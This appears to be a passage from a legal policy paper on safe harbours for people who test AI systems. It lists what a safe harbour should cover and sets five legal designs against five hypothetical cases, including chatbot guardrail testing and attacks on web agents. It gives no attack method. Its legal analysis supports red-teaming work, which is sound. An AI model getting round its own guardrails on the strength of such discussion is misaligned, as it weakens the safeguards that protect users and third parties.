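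- It should apply to contract claims, section 1201 and fraud as well as the CFAA, since a company or prosecutor could otherwise bring the same case under another law.
- It should let a tester repeat an attack often enough to measure how well it works, provided that the repetition exposes nobody else's data.
- It should preserve the claims of outsiders who did not agree to the test.
- It should state that testing outside its terms is not illegal for that reason alone. The Register of Copyrights feared that an exemption might suggest otherwise.

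Tests that might produce sexual images of children need a separate and much stricter rule, because offenders could too easily exploit a general defence.

The table applies each design to the five cases. It assumes that the narrower offence requires intent to steal, defraud or cause damage, and that the defence requires good faith, care to avoid harm and a prompt report.

| Design | Chatbot | Web page | Downloaded model | Road | Outside system |
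|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower CFAA offence | Removes the remaining doubt about hacking | Protects a tester who means no harm | Adds little, since he enters nobody's computer | No effect on traffic and endangerment laws | Adds little, since intent is already hard to prove |
| Affirmative defence | Helps if she kept records | Doubtful, because strangers' agents are at risk | Rarely needed | Should fail if the public is in danger | Weak if the company ignored warnings |
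| Immunity from civil suits | Stops the company from suing | Should not block claims by the agents' owners | Could block a claim under the licence | Should not block claims by injured people | Should not block the victim's claim |
| Ban on retaliation | Keeps her account open | Little use, since he may have no account | Could stop the developer from revoking his licence | No use | Protects staff who report the accident, not the company |
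| Right of access | Could give her a version with fewer guardrails | Could supply test agents with no real owners | Unnecessary, since he has the model | Could supply a car on a closed track | Could let outsiders inspect the test environment |
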